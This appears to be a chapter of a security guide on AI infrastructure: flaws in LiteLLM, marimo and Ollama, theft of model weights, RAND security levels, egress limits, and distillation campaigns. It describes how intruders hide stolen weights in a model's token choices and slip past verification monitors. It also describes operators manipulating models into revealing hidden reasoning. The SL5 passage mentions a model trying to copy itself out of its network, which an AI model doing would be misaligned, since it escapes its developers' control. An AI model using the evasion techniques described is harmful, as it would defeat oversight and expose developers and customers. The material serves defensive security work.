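A signature check keeps altered weights off the travel company's server, but it doesn't control who can connect to that server. The programs that run models accept requests over a network, and many store keys to other services. If such a program has no login or a flawed login check, an attacker can steal those keys without changing any artefact.

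### What each program holds

An inference server holds the weights and receives every prompt, which at the travel company includes customers' names and booking details.

A gateway can hold keys to many providers. LiteLLM, one such gateway, supports more than 100, and the security company Wiz finds it in about a third of cloud environments. Shriki (2026) notes in *Off Guard* that LiteLLM can also connect to a company's internal tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to tools and data.

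Engineers use notebooks, interactive pages that run code in small pieces, to explore data and test models. Notebooks often contain database passwords and cloud keys so that their code can reach the data.

A job scheduler spreads training and other heavy work across many machines. It is designed to run code that users submit, so anyone who can submit a job can also read the credentials on those machines. Ray, a popular open-source framework for this work, long accepted jobs without a login because its developers expected companies to run it on a trusted private network. Some companies left it open to the internet, and in a campaign that Oligo Security calls ShadowRay, attackers installed programs that mined cryptocurrency on the companies' graphics chips.

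### What a stranger could read from a LiteLLM gateway

LiteLLM gives each application a *virtual key*. When a request arrives, the gateway looks up the virtual key in its database and forwards the request with the provider's real key. Applications never receive the real keys, but the gateway stores all of them in one place.

In versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, the gateway's key lookup had a security flaw with the public identifier CVE-2026-42208. The gateway pasted the caller's key into the text of a database query, so a caller could send text that the database would treat as instructions, an attack known as SQL injection. The original advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-r75f-5x8p-qvmc* (2026), warned that someone without a login could read the gateway's database and might be able to change it. Version 1.83.7 passes the caller's text separately from the query, so the database treats it only as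 data.

In *CVE-2026-42208*, Clark (2026) of the security company Sysdig says three tables in that database matter most. One holds the virtual keys, including the master key that controls the gateway. Another holds the providers' keys, and the third holds settings that typically include the database password. Clark compares stealing this database to taking over a cloud account.

On 26 April 2026, Sysdig recorded an attacker trying to read these tables. The attacker first miscapitalised a table name and then corrected it, which suggests they had studied LiteLLM's public source code or had help from a language model. SecurityWeek reported that attackers had exploited the flaw to access the tables, but Clark saw no use of stolen keys and doesn't describe the incident as a confirmed compromise.

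LiteLLM's separate login check for MCP had a different flaw, CVE-2026-59822. The gateway treated any key it didn't recognise as one for an outside service such as GitHub and let the caller in, so any text worked as a key. The caller could then use the connected tools, which might query a database or read private code. Shriki reports that the flaw was exploitable on hundreds of gateways on the internet, and that attackers used it against Wiz's honeypots (decoy systems that record attacks). eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* reports that the honeypots also recorded cryptocurrency mining and attempts to extract credentials.

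Another flaw, CVE-2026-42271, let a logged-in user run commands on the gateway's server. The Hacker News (2026) reported that an attacker could skip the login through a flaw in Starlette, a web library that LiteLLM depends on. Companies therefore had to update both packages. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) confirmed in June that attackers were exploiting the LiteLLM flaw. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)*, nobody had confirmed that they were also exploiting the Starlette flaw.

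Researchers have continued to find serious flaws. *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* (Woollacott, 2026) reported more in October. On 6 December, OffSeq's *Threat Radar* (2026) listed one that lets anyone read files without logging in. Only one organisation has scored its severity, giving it the maximum of 10. Fixes are available, and OffSeq had no evidence of attacks.

### How soon attacks follow disclosure

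Attackers moved even faster against marimo, an open-source notebook that includes a terminal for typing commands to the server. Marimo required a login for other connections but not for the terminal. OSV's advisory *CVE-2026-39987* (2026) reports that anyone who could connect to the terminal could run any command that marimo itself could run. Version 0.23.0 fixes the flaw.

The developers published their advisory at 21:50 UTC on 8 April 2026. Sysdig set up honeypots within hours and recorded the first attack at 07:31 the next morning (*Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE*, 2026). In a later session, the attacker took a honeypot's fake cloud keys in under three minutes. No attack code was public at the time, but the advisory named the unprotected connection. Sysdig suspects that attackers use AI to turn advisories into working attacks, though it thinks a person typed the commands in this case.

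The table compares this case with others. Langflow is a tool for building AI applications. The 50-day figure comes from CybelAngel's *Top 7 Things to Know About the LiteLLM CVE-2026-42271 Exploit*.

| Flaw | Time to first known attack | Counted from |
|---|---|---|
| marimo, CVE-2026-39987 | 9 hours 41 minutes | Developers' advisory |
| Langflow, CVE-2026-33017 | Within 20 hours | Disclosure |
| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-42208 | 36 hours 7 minutes | Listing in GitHub's global database |
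| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-42208 | 5 days 7 hours | LiteLLM's own advisory |
| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-42271 | 50 days | Disclosure |

The widely reported figure of 36 hours for LiteLLM counts from 24 April, when GitHub added the project's advisory to its global database. Automatic alerts such as Dependabot's rely on that database, so companies that waited for an alert had 36 hours to act. LiteLLM had published the advisory on its own project page on 20 April, after releasing the fix, so anyone who watched that page had more than five days.

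Official vulnerability lists can be even slower. Marimo's flaw received its public CVE record nearly ten hours after the first attack, and CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited flaws two weeks later (GCVE, 2026).

These cases don't show how quickly attackers exploit a typical flaw, because many flaws are never exploited. They also reveal little about the number of victims. *Root in One Request* (Raj, Kennedy and Staicu, 2026) estimated that only tens to hundreds of marimo servers might still be exposed. The first real attack may have come earlier than the table suggests, because a honeypot records only the attacks that reach it, and a company that patches once a week can't rely on patching in time.

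### Counting the servers anyone can reach

Researchers count exposed servers by contacting addresses across the internet and recording which ones respond as a particular program would. Most published counts cover Ollama, which runs open-weight models on a company's or person's own computer. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from that computer, but changing one setting opens it to the network.

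SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the scanning company Censys, found a cumulative total of 175,108 Ollama hosts over 293 days. Of these, 36% appeared in the scans only once, while about 23,000 appeared more than 100 times and accounted for most of the activity. Nearly half of all the hosts offered tool calling, which lets a model's output trigger actions in other software.

A search of Shodan, an index of internet-connected devices, gives a figure closer to the number online at one time. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, by insecurestack, found over 25,000 Ollama servers in April 2026, compared with 1,139 in the same search by Cisco Talos in September 2025. Better indexing explains part of the increase, so the number of exposed servers probably grew much less than 22-fold. The security company Cyera put the total above 300,000 in May, according to ThaiCERT's *Critical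 Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026).

Wiz also tested whether LiteLLM gateways' logins kept strangers out. Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* dates the scan to February 2026. Of 3,074 gateways on the public internet, 294 (9.6%) accepted the default master key or required no login, so a stranger could control them without exploiting any flaw in the login check. Wiz also found a way to take full control of the server through a LiteLLM feature that let administrators add their own Python code to filter messages.

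Attackers look for such gateways. Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server* describes about 3,900 requests from 73 addresses to LiteLLM's administrative functions, including guesses at default keys.

### One unsafe pattern in several inference servers

A large model often runs as several processes, sometimes on different machines, that send each other messages. In 2024, Oligo found that Meta's Llama Stack used pickle to rebuild these messages and accepted them without a login. Anyone who could connect could send a malicious pickle and run code on the server. Storing the model in safetensors format does not prevent this attack, because the pickle arrives over the network.

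Oligo then found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. Developers had copied it from one project to another. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's developers had borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang.

Each project had to fix its own copy of the flawed code. Meta and Modular replaced pickle with formats that store only data, and vLLM's developers switched the default to a newer engine without the flaw. NVIDIA added a check that the sender holds a shared secret key. When Oligo published its findings, SGLang's fixes were incomplete and Microsoft's research server Sarathi-Serve was still vulnerable.

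Copied code is hard to track because security alerts usually identify a package by name. An alert about vLLM wouldn't reach a company that runs only SGLang, and a bill of materials that lists SGLang may not mention that one of SGLang's files came from vLLM. Oligo found thousands of connections on the public internet that used the same messaging system. Only some clearly belonged to inference servers, so the total is not a count of vulnerable AI systems.

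### Why a patch doesn't recover a stolen key

Installing a fix doesn't disable keys that an attacker has already copied. The attacker can use a provider's key from another computer without returning to the gateway. A stolen virtual key also keeps working on the patched gateway, because LiteLLM doesn't normally restrict a key to particular network addresses. The master key that led to October's malicious LiteLLM release, described by Jensen and Wang, still worked more than four months after it leaked.

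After the April flaw, LiteLLM advised companies to upgrade and, if strangers could have reached their gateway, to search the database's query history for signs of an attack. Clark recommends assuming that any such gateway was compromised and replacing every key it held. This is more disruptive but safer, since the database's query history may be incomplete. Clark also suggests checking providers' bills for unfamiliar use, though this can reveal a theft only after the thief has started using the stolen keys.

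If a flaw let attackers run commands, they may also have installed a program that survives the upgrade. The travel company would then need to rebuild the server from clean files as well as replace its keys.

### Limiting what an attacker can reach

**Private networks.** The travel company can put its gateway, inference server and notebooks on a private network. Customers don't need direct access to the gateway, because the company's website can pass their messages on. A private network would have blocked direct attacks from the internet that exploited the LiteLLM and marimo flaws, even before fixes existed. It wouldn't stop an intruder who already controlled another machine on the network. The company also needs a list of these programs, since Sysdig notes that research teams often set up notebooks without a security review.

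A server should refuse to start until its operator has set up a login with a unique key. Until a fix in 2026, LiteLLM treated every visitor as an administrator if nobody had configured a login. But a login offers no protection when the flaw is in the login check itself, as in two of the LiteLLM cases. Placing a separate program with its own login in front of the gateway would force an attacker to get past both.

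The assistant's provider key should work only for the models it uses and have a low spending limit. The booking system's credential should stay out of the gateway, so that someone who steals the gateway's keys can't cancel reservations. Permissions inside the gateway are less dependable than these restrictions. Zenity Labs found that a read-only LiteLLM account could change the configuration and take over the administrator's login, because LiteLLM didn't check whether the user was an administrator.

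**Outbound traffic limits.** The gateway needs to contact only its database, its providers and any connected tools. Blocking other destinations makes it harder for malware to send out stolen keys. The block should cover internal addresses too, because an administrator can make LiteLLM forward requests to any address, and Wiz used this to obtain cloud credentials. LiteLLM's maintainers don't treat this behavior as a vulnerability and haven't changed it. But outbound limits wouldn't have stopped the SQL injection, because the stolen data could return in the gateway's ordinary reply.

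**Isolation for uploaded content.** A flaw in Ollama, CVE-2026-7482, let a stranger upload a GGUF file whose header declared more data than the file contained. The loader then read past the end of the data into other server memory, which could hold sensitive information. The travel company could face a similar problem if it let customers upload receipts. It should open each receipt in a separate process that has no keys, no outgoing connections and no access to other customers' data, and discard that process afterwards. Starting a new process for every upload would slow replies, but the company could keep a few unused ones ready.

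## Protecting model weights from theft

An intruder who takes over an inference server may also be able to copy the weights it runs. The travel company wouldn't lose much if someone copied its base model, since anyone can already download it. For a developer that sells access to a private model, the weights may be its most valuable asset.

### What a thief gains

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains that a model's weights are the product of everything its developer spent on computing, data and research. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights pays only to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief also needs the model's architecture (how its layers fit together), but may be able to work it out from the weights.

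A developer that runs its own model can watch for misuse and close an abuser's account, but it has no such control over a stolen copy. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) pointed out that thieves can also remove the model's safety training.

A company can't disable stolen weights the way it can cancel a stolen key, and it can't stop the thief from passing them on. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two. It cited news reports about Meta's LLaMA in March 2023 and about a Mistral model in January 2024, when Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak. Theft may be more common than these reports suggest, because many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public.

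### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

The security levels that developers and standards bodies now discuss come from RAND's report. RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 attack vectors, or ways to get at a model's weights, ranging from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, wiretaps and armed break-ins. Attackers had already used the vast majority of them against real targets. The list also includes distillation (covered in the next section), which means training a copy on the model's answers.

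The researchers divided attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and estimated how easily each class could use each vector. Eight vectors were probably out of reach for the first three classes but feasible for state agencies. RAND then defined a security level for each class, made up of the measures a developer would need to stop it:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures it adds |
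|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, managed encryption keys, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Central storage, restricted ways to use the weights, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
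| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Isolated storage, limits on output built into hardware, confidential computing, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. Strength in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another, because an attacker needs only one route. If an engineer leaves a backup of the weights on a poorly protected machine, an attacker can steal it without getting past the main server's defences.

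The levels rest on expert judgement, and RAND says they are not a complete standard or a compliance regime. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but not on the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

### Limiting copies and access

A developer can't guard copies it doesn't know about, so RAND recommends keeping the weights on a small number of monitored systems. Most staff don't need to read the whole weight file. A researcher can test a model by sending it questions through a program that returns answers but doesn't let them download the weights.

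Some operations require direct access, such as moving the weights to a new data centre. A two-person rule prevents anyone from doing this alone. The developer can enforce the rule by splitting an encryption key so that neither person's part works without the other's. A thief would have to bribe or hack both people. The October attack on LiteLLM showed how the rule can fail, because the intruder stole both approvers' tokens from the same pipeline.

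RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to model weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical. Better software for using the weights indirectly would ease the conflict, since fewer people would need direct access to do their work.

Insiders are a particular concern because they already have access that an outsider would have to steal. RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2, which isn't designed to stop them. Thiergart cited an engineer who left Google with over 500 documents about chip design. Employers can screen staff before granting access and watch for unusual activity afterwards. But a private company can search only the records it may lawfully use, so it may miss a well-prepared spy whom a government investigation would catch.

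### Encryption and confidential computing

Encrypting the stored weights makes a stolen disk useless without the key, and encrypting them in transit protects them from anyone tapping the network. But a chip can't run an ordinary model on encrypted numbers, so the weights usually sit unencrypted in memory while the model runs, where an intruder with full control of the server can read them.

*Confidential computing* uses hardware to protect weights while they are in use. The weights arrive encrypted, and the chip decrypts them only inside a protected area that the rest of the computer can't read. Before anyone sends the weights or the key, the chip produces a signed statement of its identity and the software it is running. The sender checks the statement and withholds them if anything is wrong. An administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's powers, sees only encrypted data.

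RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was a promising next step, though the technology wasn't ready for production in mid-2024. Two years later, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) still found gaps. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on a protected area in the computer's main processor to isolate their memory, so that processor has to be trustworthy too. An attacker might also combine several permitted operations to leak data that none of them would leak alone.

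Commercial confidential computing products generally don't promise protection against physical attacks. Someone with physical access to a machine could tap the connections between chips or probe the parts where data is unencrypted. Electronic equipment also gives off electromagnetic signals that a skilled attacker can analyse from nearby, and a manufacturer's employee could build a weakness into the chip. Thiergart and colleagues therefore call for encrypted connections between chips, tamper detection that can erase secrets, and shielded racks. Until these protections are in place, confidential computing is more useful against an intruder on the network than against one inside the data centre.

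### Slowing a theft with an egress limit

The weights of a leading model can take up a terabyte (a trillion bytes) or more, which is far larger than most things thieves steal from computers. An *egress limit* takes advantage of this size by capping how much data can leave the protected network in a given time. If the cap is built into hardware on the only outgoing cable, it holds even when an intruder controls every computer behind it.

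The minimum time for a theft is the size of the file divided by the rate at which data can leave:

time = size / rate

Limiting how fast data can leave a network gives staff more time to notice a theft of model weights and cut the connection. One terabyte takes 100 seconds to copy at 10 gigabytes per second, but about 11.6 days at one megabyte per second. The limit has to apply to the network as a whole, because 10,000 servers sending one megabyte per second each could copy the terabyte in 100 seconds.

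A thief can also compress the weights first. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) points out that thieves can compress them much further than companies normally do, because they can accept slow decompression and repair the damage with more training. A tenfold reduction would cut the 11.6 days to about 28 hours.

### Why customers' answers set a minimum

A developer can't set the limit on outgoing data below the amount its customers need. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues estimate in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day and that a leading model's weights are about the same size. A limit that lets all this text through, about 11.6 megabytes per second, would also let a thief take the weights in about a day.

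However, the thief would have to use the entire connection. A reader of the same post objected that OpenAI would surely notice if every customer's request failed for 24 hours, and the reply conceded this. A more careful thief would use only the spare capacity. If the limit were 20% above normal traffic, the spare capacity would be 0.2 terabytes a day, and the theft would take five days.

Compressing a model's answers would allow a lower limit on how much data can leave the protected network. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) proposed placing copies of a weaker model, whose theft the developer could tolerate, inside and outside that network. The weaker model predicts the stronger model's output, so the inner copy only needs to send corrections to those predictions. The outer copy uses the corrections to reconstruct the full answer for the customer.

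The proposal optimistically estimated a hundredfold reduction, which would shrink a terabyte of daily text to 10 gigabytes. At a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, stealing a terabyte of weights would take 100 days, or 10 days if the thief first compressed them tenfold. Developers can also keep the model's intermediate reasoning inside the network, since customers often don't need it.

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the proposal and isn't a security expert, estimated about a 25% chance that it could cheaply prevent theft, excluding physical break-ins, and about a 60% chance that it would at least be a useful line of defence. Some of RAND's experts thought egress limits could be very effective without disrupting normal use, while others thought they would be disruptive and still not work.

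### Checking answers for hidden data

A patient thief can hide data in the model's answers instead of sending extra traffic. A language model scores each possible next token, and the server uses random numbers to choose among the likely ones. An intruder who controls the server can encode data in these choices, for example by using "big" for 0 and "large" for 1. Customers would still see ordinary text.

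*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) proposes a way to detect weight theft. The server running the model chooses tokens using random numbers generated from a *seed*, a starting value that determines the whole sequence. A separate, trusted server that knows the seed can rerun the prompt and work out which token the first server should have chosen. This takes less computing time than generating the answer, because the checking server can process all the tokens at once.

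The two servers sometimes produce different tokens even when no one is stealing data, because small rounding differences can change which token is chosen when two have almost equal scores. The check therefore has to allow some mismatches, and a thief can hide data among them. In tests on a model with 30 billion weights, the check cut the thief's capacity to hide data to less than 0.5% of the original. At that rate, a one-terabyte model with a terabyte of traffic a day would take more than 200 days to steal instead of one.

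In a follow-up, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) found that this check is difficult to turn into a practical alarm. They tested an alarm that went off at the first token the 2025 method classed as dangerous. It went off on nearly every stream of normal traffic and missed every attack by an intruder who didn't know the seed. The 2025 paper hadn't specified how to combine evidence over time, so a different rule might have worked better.

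Their own method adds up evidence from whole answers and gives extra weight to mismatches where the scores weren't close, since rounding rarely explains those. They set it to keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%, provided normal traffic keeps resembling the calibration traffic. It detected every attack by an intruder without the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms.

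An intruder who knows the seed is harder to catch, because they can change only the tokens where the scores were nearly tied. On one model, the method failed to detect such an intruder within 250 answers when they leaked about 0.03 bits per token. At this rate, leaking a terabyte would take roughly 260 trillion tokens, or nearly three years of output from a service producing a terabyte of text a day at about four bytes per token. But leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400 tokens, so the method can't protect small secrets on the same server.

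### The SL5 standard

In 2024, RAND concluded that SL5 wasn't yet achievable. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. The group's first draft standard, from March 2026, assumes an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The group wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

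Under the draft, the developer trains and uses its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. The weights stay there in *weight enclaves*, isolated areas that each occupy a single site. Only tested and signed software can run in an enclave, and hardware limits how much data can leave. Staff must carry larger amounts of data out on encrypted drives. At least two authorised people must be present in the secure areas at all times. The developer assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels and rescreens staff every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

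A model on this network can't serve the public. The draft is mainly for a developer whose models are most valuable for automating its own AI research. It also notes that a model might try to copy itself out of the network, but leaves specific defences against this to later versions.

The first version concentrates on buildings and hardware because they take longest to prepare. A secure area needs continuous walls, shielding against electromagnetic signals and entrances that let people through one at a time, all of which are hard to add to a finished data centre. Chip makers have to include security features before a design goes to the factory, and those features take years to develop. A developer that waited until it faced a serious threat would have to use whatever chips were on sale.

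Several problems remain unsolved. Developers' own screening may not be enough to keep out foreign agents, so they may need the government's help. Encrypted links between distant sites might also fail against a capable state. If developers had to carry all large data transfers by hand instead, training one model across several sites could become impractical.

MATS, a research training programme, reports that the SL5 team has gone beyond the written draft and is building mock data centres in coordination with leading developers. In July 2026, the US standards agency NIST held a workshop that included talks on the SL5 standard and on a RAND standard for SL3 (NIST, 2026). NIST also released a draft that month, Guo and Tomlinson's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which examines the threats to AI data centres and proposes basic security measures.

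### Whether SL5 would slow developers down too much

Among the SL4 and SL5 measures, RAND's experts disagreed most about those that would harm productivity and collaboration. Thiergart supports SL5 but shares some of these concerns. Thiergart thinks US government clearances take too long for the AI industry, and that dividing information as strictly as government programmes do would make research prohibitively slow. Few engineers would agree to move to a remote data centre. A developer that accepted all these restrictions could fall behind a competitor that didn't.

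The draft standard applies the strictest software rules only inside the weight enclaves, to limit disruption to work. Researchers and AI agents can try out new code more freely elsewhere on the isolated network, including from secure offices in other cities. The six-month switch would also let a developer postpone the most disruptive working rules until they were needed, though the developer would have to pay for the buildings and chips in advance. The mock data centres could show how much these rules slow real work, which is hard to judge from a written design.

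### How secure leading developers are

Published commitments and outside estimates are hard to compare because they use different scales. In May 2025, Anthropic described more than 100 security controls under its own ASL-3 standard. They included preliminary limits on outbound data and two-person approval for access to weights, and were mainly meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers.

ASL-3 is similar but not equivalent to RAND's SL3. Anthropic's policy, as quoted in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, promises protection against criminal groups, corporate spies and ordinary employees, but not against sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. The post argues that Anthropic probably falls short of this narrower promise, because the policy's wording would also include corporate spies at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. This argument concerns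 what the policy requires and isn't evidence that anyone has stolen weights.

Also in May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few possibly having some SL4 measures and others much further behind. The estimate fits Anthropic's focus on non-state attackers, but it was an informal judgement from someone campaigning for stronger security. Both accounts are more than a year old. Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI have since contributed to the SL5 draft, which shows interest in the standard but not that either company meets it.

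### Protecting ideas as well as weights

Even without the weights, a competitor can gain a great deal by stealing knowledge of better ways to design and train models, which RAND calls *algorithmic insights*. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023, improvements in these methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Someone who stole the latest methods could save years of research.

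Insights are harder to confine than weights because they are small and spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. An important insight may take only a few lines of code, so an egress limit that makes a terabyte take 11.6 days to transfer would let it through almost instantly. An employee can also accidentally reveal one in a conference talk or a casual conversation.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways for insights to leak and defined five insight security levels to match RAND's five classes of attacker. The experts they consulted thought every class could easily exploit human weaknesses, such as careless or bribed staff. They mainly recommend dividing information so that fewer people know a complete method. The first two security levels require little more than good ordinary security, and the third adds measures such as formal rules for classifying data.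 The top two could restrict researchers' travel and communication, which would probably disrupt daily work more than protecting weights does.

A developer doesn't have to protect its weights and its insights at the same level. It might protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. But stolen weights can reveal some of the methods behind them, so the security of its insights still depends partly on the security of its weights.

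### Published weights and small adapters

None of these controls can restore secrecy to weights that a developer has published, such as those of the travel company's base model.

The company's own adapter is private and may reflect customers' conversations, but it is too small for an egress limit to protect. With a limit of one megabyte per second, an attacker could copy out a 100-megabyte adapter in 100 seconds. The company should encrypt the stored adapter, keep as few copies as possible and let only the serving program and a few engineers read it.

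## Copying a model through its answers

Encryption and egress limits protect the weight files, but a developer that sells access to a model has to release the model's answers. A competitor can buy those answers and use them to try to recover the exact weights or imitate the model's behaviour, without entering the developer's network. Researchers have recovered only small parts of the weights this way, but imitation works well enough that the US government treats it as a security threat.

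### Recovering exact weights

A language model's last layer multiplies a list of *h* internal numbers by a fixed table of weights to produce a score for each of the tens of thousands of tokens that could come next. The scores can therefore vary in only *h* independent directions, however many questions someone asks. Someone who collects enough complete sets of scores can count those directions to find *h* and then work out the table up to a change of coordinates.

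In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues reported doing this to two small OpenAI models for under $20. The models had *h* values of 1,024 and 2,048. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. The method doesn't recover the layers underneath, so it can't produce a working copy of the model.

### How distillation copies behaviour

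Distillation trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Developers often distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes the method as widely used and legitimate. Copying a rival's model involves the same steps:

1. Collect questions that cover the skills to be copied, such as programming.
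2. Send them to the teacher and save its answers, along with any reasoning it shows.
3. Discard poor answers, such as code that fails its tests.
4. Train the student to reproduce the remaining answers one token at a time.
5. Train the student further with reinforcement learning.

To reproduce an answer *y* to a question *x*, the student has to give each of the answer's tokens a high probability. Training adjusts its weights to reduce this sum:

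L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

A token to which the student gives a probability of 0.1 adds about 2.3 to the sum, while one with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1. The student ends up with different weights from the teacher's but gives similar answers to similar questions. It doesn't necessarily learn to refuse harmful requests as the teacher does.

A *reasoning trace*, the text a model writes while working through a problem, makes distillation more efficient because it shows the student a method that works. The answer to a maths problem may be a single number, which teaches the student little about how to solve the next one. With reinforcement learning alone, the student has to find a method by trial and error, and it learns nothing from a problem it never solves.

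Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, measured this effect on maths tests. Reinforcement learning alone usually raised a student's accuracy more than distillation alone. But distillation did more to increase the number of problems the student could solve at least once in many tries, which gave later reinforcement learning more correct solutions to learn from. Students trained with both methods did best. The researchers could test the combination only on models with up to 3 billion weights, but they expect large developers to combine the methods too.

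### The September 2026 warning

In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) alleges that the companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. It describes distillation as the core of their development strategy.

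| Company | Period | What the agencies allege |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Copied reasoning and specialist skills, such as legal work, to train R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Since mid-2025 | Used GPT-4o data to train Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Used Claude models and GPT-5 to improve programming and customer-service dialogue |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Copied reasoning and programming skills from Claude and Gemini for its M2 model |
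| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Used Claude and GPT models to improve Step 4's coding and agent functions |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus |

The companies allegedly sent requests through cloud providers, resellers that hide who the customer is, and a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations". They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. When a US company blocked one route, their systems switched to another automatically.

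The advisory specifies which models and skills the companies targeted, but its entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot don't include the records behind the accusations. The DeepSeek entry covers late 2024 to mid-2025 but lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, even though OpenAI had published its weights for anyone to use. These problems don't disprove the main accusation, but they make the lists less reliable as evidence of what a particular model was trained on.

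The agencies say the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", a weaker claim than saying the government directed them. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. Javaheri and colleagues note that a rebuttal to earlier allegations against DeepSeek was published in 2025, and that others later revived those allegations.

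### What the developers disclosed

US developers had already published their own accusations. In February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, it linked more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). The two totals may overlap.

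These are small amounts for a large provider. If an exchange averaged 1,000 tokens, 23 million exchanges would contain about 92 gigabytes of text, less than a tenth of the terabyte that OpenAI may produce in a day. A provider is therefore unlikely to notice a campaign by looking at its total traffic.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an attempt to obtain its models' hidden reasoning that began in early July. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing the reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database. Downing (2026), in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, reports 16,000 extraction requests across 4,000 accounts. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass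 used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that the company offered no hard evidence.

### Reasoning that could move between models

Some providers encrypt a model's reasoning to hide it from customers. They send the encrypted block to the customer's program, which returns it with the next request so that the model can continue its work. Because the provider's systems can decrypt the block, its secrecy depends both on the encryption and on which models will accept it in which conversations.

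In October 2026 the security company Xint reported a flaw in how OpenAI compacted conversations. The flaw let researchers move reasoning traces from one OpenAI model to another, which could make distillation cheaper, according to Townsend (2026) in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* had described a similar flaw at leading providers that could let a weaker model reveal a stronger one's reasoning.

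A provider can reduce this risk by tying each block to the conversation that produced it. OpenAI's interface now does this, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026). If someone edits an earlier message, the interface drops the reasoning that followed it. OpenAI also checks the requests its models send to outside tools, in case they contain hidden reasoning.

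### Finding the accounts behind a campaign

A rate limit caps how many requests an account can send, so a copier can get around it by opening more accounts. The accounts in Anthropic's February disclosure averaged about 670 exchanges each, or 22 a day if spread over a month, which an ordinary programmer might send. The accounts in OpenAI's case averaged four extraction requests each. A limit low enough to stop either campaign would make the service useless to many honest customers.

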